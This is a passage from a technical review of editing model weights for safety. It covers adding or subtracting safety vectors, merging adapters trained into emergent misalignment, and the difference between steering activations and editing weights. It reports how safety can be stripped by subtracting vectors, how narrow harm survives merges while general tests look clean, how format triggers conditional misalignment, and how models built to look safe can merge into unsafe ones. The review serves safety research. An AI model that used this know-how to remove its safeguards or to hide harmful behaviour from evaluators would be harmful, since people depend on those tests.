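The same caution applies to the test of EnchTable's components, which removed the rescaling and the layer weights together. Without them, the tangent-space vector left the programming model's accuracy unchanged and its average unsafe rate at 80.6%, compared with 80.2% before any edit. With both, the unsafe rate fell to 2.9%, but most of that gain may come from making the vector long enough rather than from avoiding interference. Tangent-space training clearly mattered, since a vector from ordinary harmful fine-tuning reduced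 the unsafe rate only to 63.7%, even with rescaling and layer weights.

When Wu and colleagues increased the relative length of the safety vector, the programming model's unsafe rate fell until the vector was about 12% as long as the task vector, then rose again. The model's accuracy fell throughout. Training the unaligned copy for too long produced a less useful safety vector, presumably because the copy overfitted to its harmful examples.

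### Filtering the vector

Another approach is to remove the parts of the vector that do not concern safety. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, give the aligned model 128 harmful requests with safe refusals and record the outputs of each layer. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which these outputs vary most. If P is the projection onto the leading directions, the edit is

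θ_new = θ_ft + λPδ_safe

The method removes any change the safety vector makes outside those directions. It chooses the number of directions separately for each layer, keeping more in layers where safety information seems more widely spread.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on models whose fine-tuning data included harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, was 63% accurate and refused 12% of CatQA's harmful questions. Adding the whole safety vector with RESTA raised refusals to 62% but lowered accuracy to 25%. Adding the filtered vector raised refusals to 99% and left accuracy at 64%. The whole vector lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the same task only from 68% to 63%, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model.

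The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This made the model safer, but its score on a test of instruction following fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. They then added only the filtered part of the weight difference from this training to the original model. The edited model was as safe as the trained model on both safety tests and scored 81.9% for instruction following. Much of what safety training changes therefore appears to be unnecessary for safety.

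*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler filter that keeps the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values, as in the first step of TIES. It subtracts a harmful task vector, which is equivalent to adding a safety vector. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark that produced an unsafe reply.

| Model | No edit | Whole vector | Trimmed vector |
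|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 19.8% | 21.7% | 12.9% |
| Mistral chat | 61.0% | 63.1% | 39.8% |
| WizardMath | 79.6% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| LlamaMath | 56.7% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2% | 59.8% | 62.1% |

Both versions of the vector improved safety in the three fine-tuned models in the lower rows, and trimming made a clear difference only for LlamaMath. Surprisingly, the whole vector made the two ordinary chat models slightly less safe in nine of ten comparisons across five benchmarks, while the trimmed vector made them safer in all ten. As with personality traits, reversing a weight change did not reliably reverse its effect.

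The full method also steers the model's activations towards safe replies, which lowered the AdvBench figures further, to 6.2% for Llama 2 and 37.7% for WizardMath. Hazra and colleagues tested this combination on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Refusals fell from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama 2 and also fell for all three fine-tuned models, but rose from 5.2% to 5.7% for Mistral. The combination therefore improved safety without generally increasing refusals of harmless requests.

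### What subtraction can show

Subtracting a safety vector at full strength from the model it came from gives

θ_aligned − δ_safe = θ_aligned − (θ_aligned − θ_unaligned) = θ_unaligned

This is exactly the copy that researchers had already trained to be harmful. Its harmfulness therefore says nothing about whether weight arithmetic works.

A more informative experiment would subtract the vector from a separate fine-tune, such as a medical or programming model, because the resulting weights would be new. If that model became harmful but kept its specialist skill, the vector would have transferred. The main experiments on RESTA, EnchTable, LSSF and Safety Arithmetic add safety to fine-tuned models and do not include this test. The 2022 toxicity experiment did not test this either, because it subtracted a harmful vector to make a model safer.

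Subtracting only part of a vector is also informative, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did something close to this. They mixed the weights of instruction-tuned models with those of the pre-trained models from which they came. In a straight-line mixture with weight w on the instruction-tuned model,

θ(w) = (1 − w)θ_pre + wθ_instruct = θ_instruct − (1 − w)(θ_instruct − θ_pre)

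so w = 0.9 subtracts a tenth of the difference. That difference contains everything the model learned after pre-training, not just safety. The researchers' main method also follows a curved path between the two models, so the correspondence is approximate.

The aim was to correct overconfidence. On a knowledge test, instruction tuning had raised Gemma-3-12B's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) from 0.02 to 0.53. An equal mixture of the base and instruction-tuned models halved this error and raised accuracy from 39.8% to 44.1%. Developers therefore have an ordinary reason to move a model back towards its base, regardless of how this affects its safety.

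Hu and colleagues measured the effect on safety with the ToxiGen test, scored here so that a higher number means a safer model. The table shows these scores beside Gemma's accuracy on an instruction-following test.

| Part of the difference subtracted | Gemma-3-12B, safety | Gemma-3-12B, instruction following | Qwen-2.5-7B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 77.1% | 82.8 |
| 10% | 58.2 | 76.2% | 58.1 |
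| 20% | 58.1 | 67.1% | 58.0 |
| 30% | 54.6 | 55.5% | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5% | 58.5 |
| All (pre-trained model) | 43.2 | 19.4% | 60.3 |

Subtracting the first tenth of the safety vector removed about two thirds of Gemma's safety advantage over the pre-trained model but hardly affected its ability to follow instructions. Qwen lost all of its advantage at the same step. Gemma's safety score fell by 28.2 points, whereas a linear response would have lowered it by only 4.3.

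The exact size of this drop is uncertain. The pre-trained Gemma model and the three mixtures closest to it all scored 43.2, so the test may have a floor that hides gradual changes. Gemma's scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed between 56.2% and 58.8% throughout, so the mixtures differed much more in which statements they would produce or endorse than in how much hazardous knowledge they had.

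Hu and colleagues also went in the other direction, adding more of the difference to an instruction-tuned model. As w rose from 1.1 to 2, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 10.3% on instruction following and from 55.1% to 0.6% on difficult mathematics problems. Adding a single personality vector at a strength of 2 had caused little loss, perhaps because these vectors came from much shorter training and changed the weights less.

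### Does the vector isolate safety?

The success of filtering might suggest that safety has its own region of weight space, which developers could protect during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion weights. They used singular value decomposition to find the leading directions of two kinds of weight difference, one between an aligned model and its pre-trained base, and the other between the base and a copy fine-tuned only on safe replies.

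Next, they fine-tuned the safer models on either mathematics problems or a general collection of harmful examples. Both kinds of update had about the same share of their squared length in the leading directions, and that share was no larger than in random directions. If the leading directions were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have had a larger share there than the mathematical updates.

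The leading directions had a stronger effect on behaviour. When the researchers kept only the part of an update that lay within them, the model learned more of both mathematics and harmful behaviour than when they kept an equally large part in random directions. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, and used an automated judge to score harmfulness from 1 to 5.

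| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 61% | 1.47 |
| Within half of the random directions | 64% | 1.57 |
| Within the leading half of the safety directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| All | 73% | 1.99 |

The two middle rows differ slightly, but in the same way on both measures. Removing the leading directions from an update was no better as a defence. It reduced mathematical ability faster than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training of any kind is especially effective in these directions.

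They also compared the main directions of different updates. The greatest overlap was between harmful and mathematical updates for aligned models, and between mathematical and safety updates for models trained only on safe replies. This suggests that safety has no region of its own, since harmful training undoes what safety training builds and the two should overlap in any such region.

These results do not necessarily contradict the claim by Zhou and colleagues that safety occupies a region separate from general abilities, because the two experiments tested different things. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a set of directions is useful only for safety. Safety addition uses one particular update, and it can succeed even if other kinds of learning use the same directions.

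A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this can happen. Suppose the first input signals a harmful request and the second a mathematics problem. The rows of each matrix correspond to the outputs, and the columns to the inputs:

| Update | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mathematics | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both updates change only the first output, so projecting the mathematics update onto the safety update's leading output direction keeps all of it, and removing that direction deletes it. The direction is therefore not specific to safety by the standard of Ponkshe and colleagues. Yet adding the safety update changes the first output by 1 for a harmful request and does not change it for a mathematics problem. Adding it therefore improves safety without affecting mathematics, because the two updates respond to different inputs.

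The filter in LSSF fits this account. It removes parts of the safety vector, and the improved accuracy shows that those parts were lowering accuracy. The remaining directions may still serve other purposes. In a real model, the inputs that signal harm overlap with those that signal other things, so adding a safety vector will usually reduce some of the model's abilities. This may be why the loss varied so much between models.

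Ponkshe and colleagues took their safety directions from differences with a pre-trained base, which include general learning even when the training data contain only safe replies. A vector made from a deliberately harmful copy also includes general learning. Such a vector is the update from harmful fine-tuning with its sign reversed, and in the aligned models the main directions of that update overlapped most with those of the mathematical update. This fits the damage that RESTA did to several models. However, Ponkshe and colleagues did not add a vector made from a harmful copy to other fine-tuned models, so their results do not show how well it can restore safety.

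Wu and colleagues' results more directly challenge defences such as Safe LoRA, which project a fine-tune's update onto alignment directions. On the Llama 3 mathematics model, Safe LoRA cut accuracy from 59.7% to 3.0% and raised the average unsafe rate from 47.1% to 57.6%. On the LoRA programming model, however, it reduced the unsafe rate from 27.3% to 2.7% while accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projection can therefore work for some fine-tunes without a separate safety region, but it does not guarantee that a model will keep its other skills.

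## Does misalignment survive when models are merged?

Developers often merge models to combine their skills, and one of the models may have a harmful trait that nobody meant to include. Whether the trait survives depends largely on the other models. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, found that broad misalignment persisted when both models in a merge had it, and almost disappeared from an equal merge when only one did. The narrower harmful behaviour that the misaligned model had learned in training faded more slowly, so a merged model can pass a general test but still give dangerous advice on one subject.

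### How the merges worked

Zhou and Rodolà used four publicly released LoRA adapters. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each had one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. All four adapters cause the broad harmful behaviour known as emergent misalignment.

To merge two adapters with weight updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the researchers calculated

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

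and added the result to the original model. Here λ is the second adapter's share of the merge, so raising it weakens the first adapter. In some merges both adapters were misaligned. In others the second was a benign adapter from an unrelated task, so that the merge diluted the misaligned one.

The researchers also rescaled the second adapter so that its update to each part of the model had the same length as the first adapter's. Without this step, λ would be a poor measure of each adapter's influence. If one update has length 5 and the other has length 1, the first contributes a length of 2.5 to an equal mix and the second contributes 0.5.

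Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, show how much a difference in length between task vectors can matter. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to grade how harmful medical prompts are and another to refuse harmful requests. The refusal copy's task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. A plain average of the two models still refused 81% of adversarial prompts, compared with 88% before the merge, but accuracy at grading harm fell from 77% to 13%. Length may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers cut the refusal training data to the size of the grading data, which made large weight changes much rarer, the averaged model still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly.

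Zhou and Rodolà measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored. They measured narrow harm by moving the same questions into the adapter's training subject, for example by having a doctor ask how to make a quick buck. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent replies that an automated judge scored as misaligned. A second automated judge from another developer largely agreed with the first, and a person who rated 62 replies reached the same verdict as the first judge on 90% of them.

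### Two misaligned adapters, or one

The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after each merge.

| Model and second adapter | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned | 89% | 91% | 84% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign | 78% | 62% | 51% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned | 92% | 86% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
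| Llama, benign | 77% | 45% | 30% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

When two misaligned adapters are merged, 100% is the weighted average of their separate misalignment rates. When a misaligned adapter is merged with a benign one, 100% is the misaligned adapter's original rate.

As an example of how to read the first row, suppose the Qwen medical adapter gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and the financial adapter to 40%. At λ = 0.4, the weighted average is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 40% = 34%. The merge retains 96% of this, so about 33% of its answers are misaligned. If the medical adapter is merged with a benign adapter instead, only 10% of its original 30% remains, so 3% of answers are misaligned. That is far below the 18% (0.6 × 30%) expected if misalignment fell in proportion to the medical adapter's share.

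The variation within the first and third rows probably means little, because each figure for a pair of misaligned adapters comes from about 480 answers. At a true misalignment rate of 30%, sampling error alone could move retention by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

Simple algebra suggests why a shared trait survives. Suppose each misaligned adapter consists of a common part m, which causes the broad misalignment, and a part d that is specific to its subject:

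ΔW₁ = m + d₁

ΔW₂ = m + d₂

(1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂ = m + (1 − λ)d₁ + λd₂

Averaging two vectors keeps their common part, m, at full strength for any λ. If the partner is benign, m shrinks to (1 − λ)m. Subtracting one vector from the other to produce a contrastive vector cancels the part they share.

Zhou and Rodolà cite earlier evidence that emergent misalignment concentrates along a common direction in models' activations, which makes a common part in the weights plausible. Their own tests measured behaviour, so the split into m and d remains an assumption. That split also implies that a trait could fade even if several adapters share it. In an equal merge of four adapters, two of them misaligned, m would fall to half strength, as it would in an equal merge of one misaligned adapter and one benign one.

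### Narrow harm outlasts broad harm

The harmful behaviour that an adapter learned directly was harder to dilute than its broad misalignment. At λ = 0.4 with a benign partner, the Qwen medical adapter kept 37% of its harmful behaviour on medical questions but only 10% of its broad misalignment. This gap of 27 percentage points was up from 8 points at λ = 0.1.

The same pattern appeared across the four adapters and seven values of λ. Retention was significantly higher for narrow harm than for broad misalignment in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and significantly lower in none. On Llama, merging with a mathematics adapter or a retrieval adapter gave the same overall result. But the size of the gap varied. When the researchers diluted the Qwen adapters with random numbers at λ = 0.25, the medical adapter kept 67% of its narrow harm and 38% of its broad misalignment, while the financial adapter kept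 88% and 87%.

This gap can make a test for broad misalignment misleading. Suppose the original medical adapter gives harmful answers to 60% of medical questions and 30% of general ones. At λ = 0.4, these rates fall to about 22% and 3%. Someone who asks the merged model 20 general questions has a better than even chance of seeing no harmful answers, whereas 20 medical questions would almost certainly produce at least one.

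The risk is greatest when the merge only partly dilutes the harmful adapter. Averaged over the four adapters, narrow harm kept at least half its original strength up to λ = 0.3. By λ = 0.5, little narrow harm or broad misalignment remained in the tests that compared merging methods. The merging method also affects how much survives. On Qwen at λ = 0.1, plain averaging left 85% of both behaviours, while TIES left 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow harm. A strongly aligned partner can remove both behaviours even at a 10% share, as the retrieval adapter did when the researchers merged at natural scale, without rescaling.

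Even without merging, broad harm can be reduced while narrow harm remains. Interleaving other data with harmful training examples reduced broad misalignment in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), but left harmful behaviour on the training subject about as strong as with no defence.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a related problem when they diluted harmful training data instead of weights. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The questions had nothing to do with insecure code, so the misalignment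 was broad, but it appeared only in a format familiar from training.

If merged models behave similarly, testing them on each adapter's training subject won't be enough. The tests should also imitate the format of the training data.

### Is dilution more than shrinking the adapter?

Merging a misaligned adapter with a benign one multiplies the misaligned adapter by 1 − λ and adds λ times the benign adapter. If the multiplication accounts for the whole effect on misalignment, a developer could get the same safety benefit by reducing the misaligned adapter's scaling coefficient, without merging. Zhou and Rodolà report that a control that only scales the adapter down gave results in the same direction as their other tests, but they give no figures for it.

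The next table gives a rough comparison from their other experiments. Each edit in it leaves, on average, three quarters of the original adapter. One edit sets a random quarter of the entries to zero, as DARE does, but without rescaling the remaining entries.

| Edit | Broad misalignment kept, Qwen | Broad misalignment kept, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Medical adapter, benign partner at λ = 0.25 | 51% | 30% |
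| Medical adapter, random partner at λ = 0.25 | 38% | 36% |
| Random quarter of the entries set to zero | 48% | 36% |

The three edits disturb the adapter in very different ways but remove similar amounts of misalignment. At half strength, merging equally with a benign partner and removing a random half of the entries both left about 1% misalignment on each model. Shrinking the adapter therefore probably accounts for much of the effect. The comparison can't confirm this, because each edit also adds some disturbance, and scaling the adapter down without that disturbance might leave more misalignment.

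Shrinking could also explain why narrow harm lasts longer. Suppose an adapter pushes a model towards harmful answers with a strength of 10 on medical questions and 6 on general ones, and a harmful answer requires a push of at least 4. Reducing the adapter to 60% lowers the pushes to 6 and 3.6, so only the medical answers stay harmful, even though both pushes shrank by the same proportion.

Zhou and Rodolà explain the gap differently. They argue that an adapter stores its trained behaviour redundantly, so the behaviour can survive the loss of many entries, while broad misalignment lacks this protection. As evidence, they report that when they kept only random subsets of each adapter's entries, narrow harm had higher retention than broad misalignment in all 30 tests. But random removal also weakens the adapter on average, so the threshold in the example above would produce the same pattern.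 Zhou and Rodolà also recalculated their dilution results with different cut-offs for the judge's scores, and the order never reversed. This makes it unlikely that the scoring caused the gap, but it doesn't rule out a threshold inside the model.

Keeping only the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's entries preserved 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither. The researchers conclude that large weight changes carry the behaviour.

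Much of this contrast comes from length, because the two subsets have equal numbers of entries but very different lengths. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest quarter contains about 72% of the adapter's squared length, compared with 25% for a random quarter. A random three quarters, with about 75%, is a fairer match for the largest quarter, and it preserved 48% of the broad misalignment. On Llama, the largest quarter preserved 57% and a random three quarters preserved 36%. Large entries do seem to matter more, even when the subsets have similar lengths.

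### An ability that merging did not reproduce

In the examples so far, at least one adapter already had the behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà also studied an ability that was weak in two separately trained adapters but much stronger in one trained on both tasks together. The adapters were activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's internal activations. One was trained to classify activations, another to answer questions about system prompts, and the third to do both. The researchers tested whether each oracle could find a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal, a task none of the oracles had been trained on.

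On Qwen3-8B, neither separate oracle found the word more than 9.5% of the time, while the joint oracle found it 23.7% of the time. Merges of the separate oracles found it between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's ability to classify activations (measured above chance) but only 53% of its ability to find the word.

Choosing a different λ would not help, because joint training changed the weights in ways that no weighted sum of the two separate updates could reproduce. The best weighted sum accounted for only 37% of the joint update's squared length. With only the remaining part applied, the model found no secret words, but adding that part to the weighted sum restored the joint oracle's full performance.

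Merging two adapters therefore does not reliably predict how a model trained on both datasets together will behave. The experiment tested a useful ability, and it is still unknown whether misalignment, too, can appear only under joint training.

### Does one bad model spoil a merge?

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to Choudhary and colleagues. Zhou and Rodolà, however, found that a misaligned adapter lost 99% of its broad misalignment in an equal merge. The results may differ because the two papers measured different behaviours. Hammoud and colleagues classified replies to harmful prompts, whereas Zhou and Rodolà asked ordinary questions and looked for harmful answers. A merged model could stop giving harmful advice in reply to ordinary questions and still give it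 when someone asks for it.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added two task vectors separately to three chat models, at strengths from 0.2 to 1. One vector came from a mathematics fine-tune and the other from an "uncensored" fine-tune altered to stop it refusing. They then made 400 direct harmful requests and counted a reply as harmful only if two classifiers agreed.

| Model | Harmful replies, original | Mathematics vector added | Uncensored vector added |
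|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

On Qwen and Llama, the result depended on the vector. The vector from the uncensored fine-tune made the models steadily more harmful as its strength increased, and four merging methods gave nearly the same results. At full strength, however, plain addition of a single vector recreates the uncensored fine-tune, so the highest figures are weak evidence about the effects of combining models. The apparent improvement from the mathematics vector is also doubtful, because Ma and colleagues trace most of it to how their classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text.

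Mistral complied with almost half of the requests before merging, and even the mathematics vector made it less safe. A merge can therefore reduce safety without including a misaligned model if the original model's refusals are weak. Merging can also improve safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) tested adding an aligned model's weight changes to those of specialist models. Medical and financial versions of Llama 3 became as safe as the aligned model and kept nearly all of their expertise. A programming version of Qwen2.5 also became safer, but a mathematics version lost both safety and mathematical ability. The medical and financial models may have been easy to repair because they were unsafe mainly from lack of safety training, whereas the uncensored fine-tunes had lost refusals they once had.

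Merging can preserve safety when all the merged models reliably refuse harmful requests. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, fine-tuned Llama-2 chat models on ordinary tasks such as following instructions, programming and mathematics. Merges of the resulting models still refused almost all direct harmful requests. However, other fine-tunes of a safe model may not merge safely, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as it did in the RESTA experiments, and that damage would carry over into a merge.

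Hu and colleagues argue that a mixture of a chat model and its pre-trained base must be at least as safe as the base. But several of their Qwen mixtures scored slightly below the base on the safety test. In a non-linear network, a mixture's behaviour isn't guaranteed to lie between that of the two models.

The evidence on emergent misalignment covers fewer cases than the evidence on refusals. Zhou and Rodolà tested it in only two model families and merged only LoRA adapters. Merging whole models also mixes weights that these adapters don't change, such as the embedding and unembedding weights. Broad and narrow harm might fade at different rates in whole-model merges.

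None of the models in these experiments were designed to become harmful after merging. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models built to look safe on their own can merge into an unsafe one, so developers need to test the merged model as well as its component models.

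## How does editing weights differ from steering activations?

Task vectors, safety vectors and merges change a model's stored weights, whereas activation steering changes only its activations. Within a single layer the two are closely related, but a steering vector shifts the activations by the same amount and in the same direction for every input, while a weight edit can cause a large shift for some inputs, none for others and a shift in the opposite direction for others.

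### One equation for both

Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying an activation vector h by a weight matrix W and adding a fixed vector b, called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both kinds of intervention as a change to this step:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + b + m₂Δb

Here ΔW is a change to the matrix, Δb is a change to the bias, and m₁ and m₂ are scaling coefficients. Subtracting the original output, Wh + b, leaves the shift that the intervention causes:

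Δh = m₁ΔW h + m₂Δb

Activation steering changes only the bias. Its shift, m₂Δb, does not contain h, so it is the same for every input. A LoRA adapter changes only the weight matrix, by ΔW = BA, so its shift depends on the input. Fine-tuning the whole layer can change both the matrix and the bias. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, while a rank-16 adapter has 131,072.

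Steering has the same effect as changing the bias only if it adds the vector at every position in the text. Some methods add it only at chosen positions, such as the last token of the prompt, and a stored bias can't be limited in this way.

### What a rank-one edit does

The simplest weight edit has rank one. It is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, and its effect on an input is

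ΔW h = u(vᵀh) = (v·h)u

The edit adds u in proportion to v·h, so v determines how strongly each input triggers the edit and u determines what the edit adds. Suppose h has two entries, where the first measures how strongly the user's message invites agreement and the second measures how far the model leans towards agreeing. With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), we can compare the edit with a steering vector equal to u.

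| User's message | h | v·h | Weight edit adds | Steering adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an opinion | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Insists on an opinion | (3, 1) | 3 | (0, 6) | (0, 2) |
| Asks a factual question | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Asks for criticism | (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |

The weight edit and steering have the same effect on the first message. On the factual question, the weight edit has no effect, while steering still pushes the model towards agreement. When the user asks for criticism, the two methods push the model in opposite directions.

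The constant vector that best approximates a weight edit's effect, in average squared error, is ΔWμ, where μ is the average input. In the table, v·h averages 0.75, so this vector is (0, 1.5). It is a good substitute for the edit only if v·h stays close to its average, which depends on both the inputs and the edit.

An adapter of rank r sums r such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering, in which the rows of A detect features of the input and the columns of B are the directions those features switch on.

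Steering that depends on the input can also be a weight edit. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, weaken certain directions in a model's final activation just before the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into scores for the next word. For a single direction v of length 1 and a strength α,

W_U(h − α(v·h)v) = (W_U − αW_U vvᵀ)h

The left side edits the activation and the right side edits the weights. In the notation above, the weight edit is rank-one, with u = −αW_U v. Many recent "steering" methods add shifts that depend on the input, which makes them closer to weight edits than to ordinary steering, which adds a constant vector.

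### Adapters that act like steering vectors

Although a weight edit can affect different inputs differently, training can produce one that affects them all in nearly the same way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that infer an unstated fact from their training data. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances between "City 12345" and other cities, then tested whether it could name the city. In another, they trained it to choose risky options and asked it to describe its attitude to risk.

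They trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer and recorded the vector that each adapter added at 40 positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between any two of an adapter's vectors almost always had an absolute value close to 1. This means each adapter's vectors lay almost entirely along one direction, although its rank allowed up to 64 independent directions.

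This result shows that the adapters behaved like rank-one edits, but not that v·h was constant, because the absolute value of a cosine doesn't depend on a vector's length or sign. A stricter test replaced an adapter with a fixed vector that had the adapter's main direction and average strength. On a task about unnamed mathematical functions, these vectors performed almost as well as the adapter in early layers, but they were less consistent and generalised less well, so some of the adapter's effect evidently depended on the input.

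Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on the city, function and risk tasks. For cities and functions, however, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so the intervention still depended on the input. The comparison of directions also covered only single-layer adapters, so it does not show that fine-tuning every layer amounts to steering.

A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They always added it to the last token, yet the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so it has an effect only when the trigger is present. Later layers can therefore respond differently to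 different inputs, even though the shift at the steered layer is always the same.

Averaging the activation shifts that a fine-tune causes can also produce a steering vector. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived such a vector from a narrow harmful fine-tune and reproduced broad misalignment by adding it to a model's activations.

### When can an activation shift replace a weight update?

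Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small weight changes with small activation shifts in the MLP, a part of each layer that processes every token separately. In most current models it computes

W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. To first order, a shift Δh in the MLP's input has the same effect as changing W_g and W_u if

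W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h

The same Δh must satisfy both conditions, so an exact match may not exist. Changing W_d also adds the term ΔW_d m, where m is the vector that W_d multiplies. Steering the MLP's input does not produce a matching term, but steering its output can.

Fine-tuning may also change the attention modules, which lie outside the MLP. Adila and colleagues therefore steer at the end of the layer, after the attention and MLP outputs have been added together. If h_ft and h_base are the activations there with and without fine-tuning, adding the shift h_ft − h_base to h_base reproduces the fine-tuned layer's output exactly. A constant vector works only if this shift is the same for every input. Because the shift can vary, the practical problem is to find a simple rule that generates it.

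Steering can fail to reproduce the effect of a weight edit. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. A weight edit that doubles F changes these outputs to 3 and −1. Adding a constant to the output can't match both, because the constant would need to be 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. Rescaling the output can't either, because the factor would need to be 1.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The weight edit changes only F(x), while steering at the end of the layer changes the whole sum.

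For many skills, adding a constant vector still achieves most of what full fine-tuning does. Adila and colleagues trained four models on six tests of language and reasoning. Adding one trained vector per layer gave average scores 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning. Input-dependent rank-one adapters scored 0.9 to 2.8 points below it.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, found a similar pattern when they trained models on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. On three base models, constant vectors at every layer achieved 88% to 94% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and rank-4 LoRA adapters achieved 97% to 98%. The researchers infer from the constant vectors' success that the base models already had the skill and that training only made them use it. If the same is true of a behavioural trait, steering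 should be able to produce much of the effect of a weight edit.

### Preference and utility

Xu and colleagues compared three interventions in one middle layer each of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: direct changes to the MLP's output matrix, LoRA adapters on the same matrix, and steering vectors. They targeted psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

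The researchers separate how far an intervention moves a model towards a trait from how much it damages the model's answers. For each question q, they take one answer that shows the trait, A₊, and a matching one that shows its opposite, A₋. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model gives to these answers. Then

preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

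Preference measures how likely the model is to give one answer rather than the other, and utility measures how likely it is to give either of them rather than anything else. Suppose the answer that shows the trait has probability P₊ = 0.3 and the other has P₋ = 0.1. Preference is log 3, or 1.1, and utility is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.4. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.18 and 0.02, preference rises to 2.2 because P₊ is now nine times P₋ instead of three times, but utility falls to −1.4 because the model now gives one of the two answers only 20% of the time, down from 40%.

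The utility measure treats both answers as equally good and avoiding them as failure at the task, so a model that switched to a different but sensible answer would also lose utility.

All three interventions produced similar curves. As the scaling coefficient m moved away from zero, the preference curve was almost straight at first, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, fell as the intervention grew stronger in either direction, and then levelled off.

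The single-layer design helps explain the similarity. For a given input, each method shifts the edited layer's output by m times a fixed vector, either ΔW h or Δb. As m changes, the activation moves along a straight line, and the same later layers process it. A task vector that edits every layer works differently because its changes to early layers also change the inputs to the later edited layers. The response to small edits is linear, but it may stop being linear at a different strength for a full task vector.

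Xu and colleagues explain the decline by assuming that a model can reliably use only the region of activations it encountered in training. For positive m, they describe the loss of reliability with a factor

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

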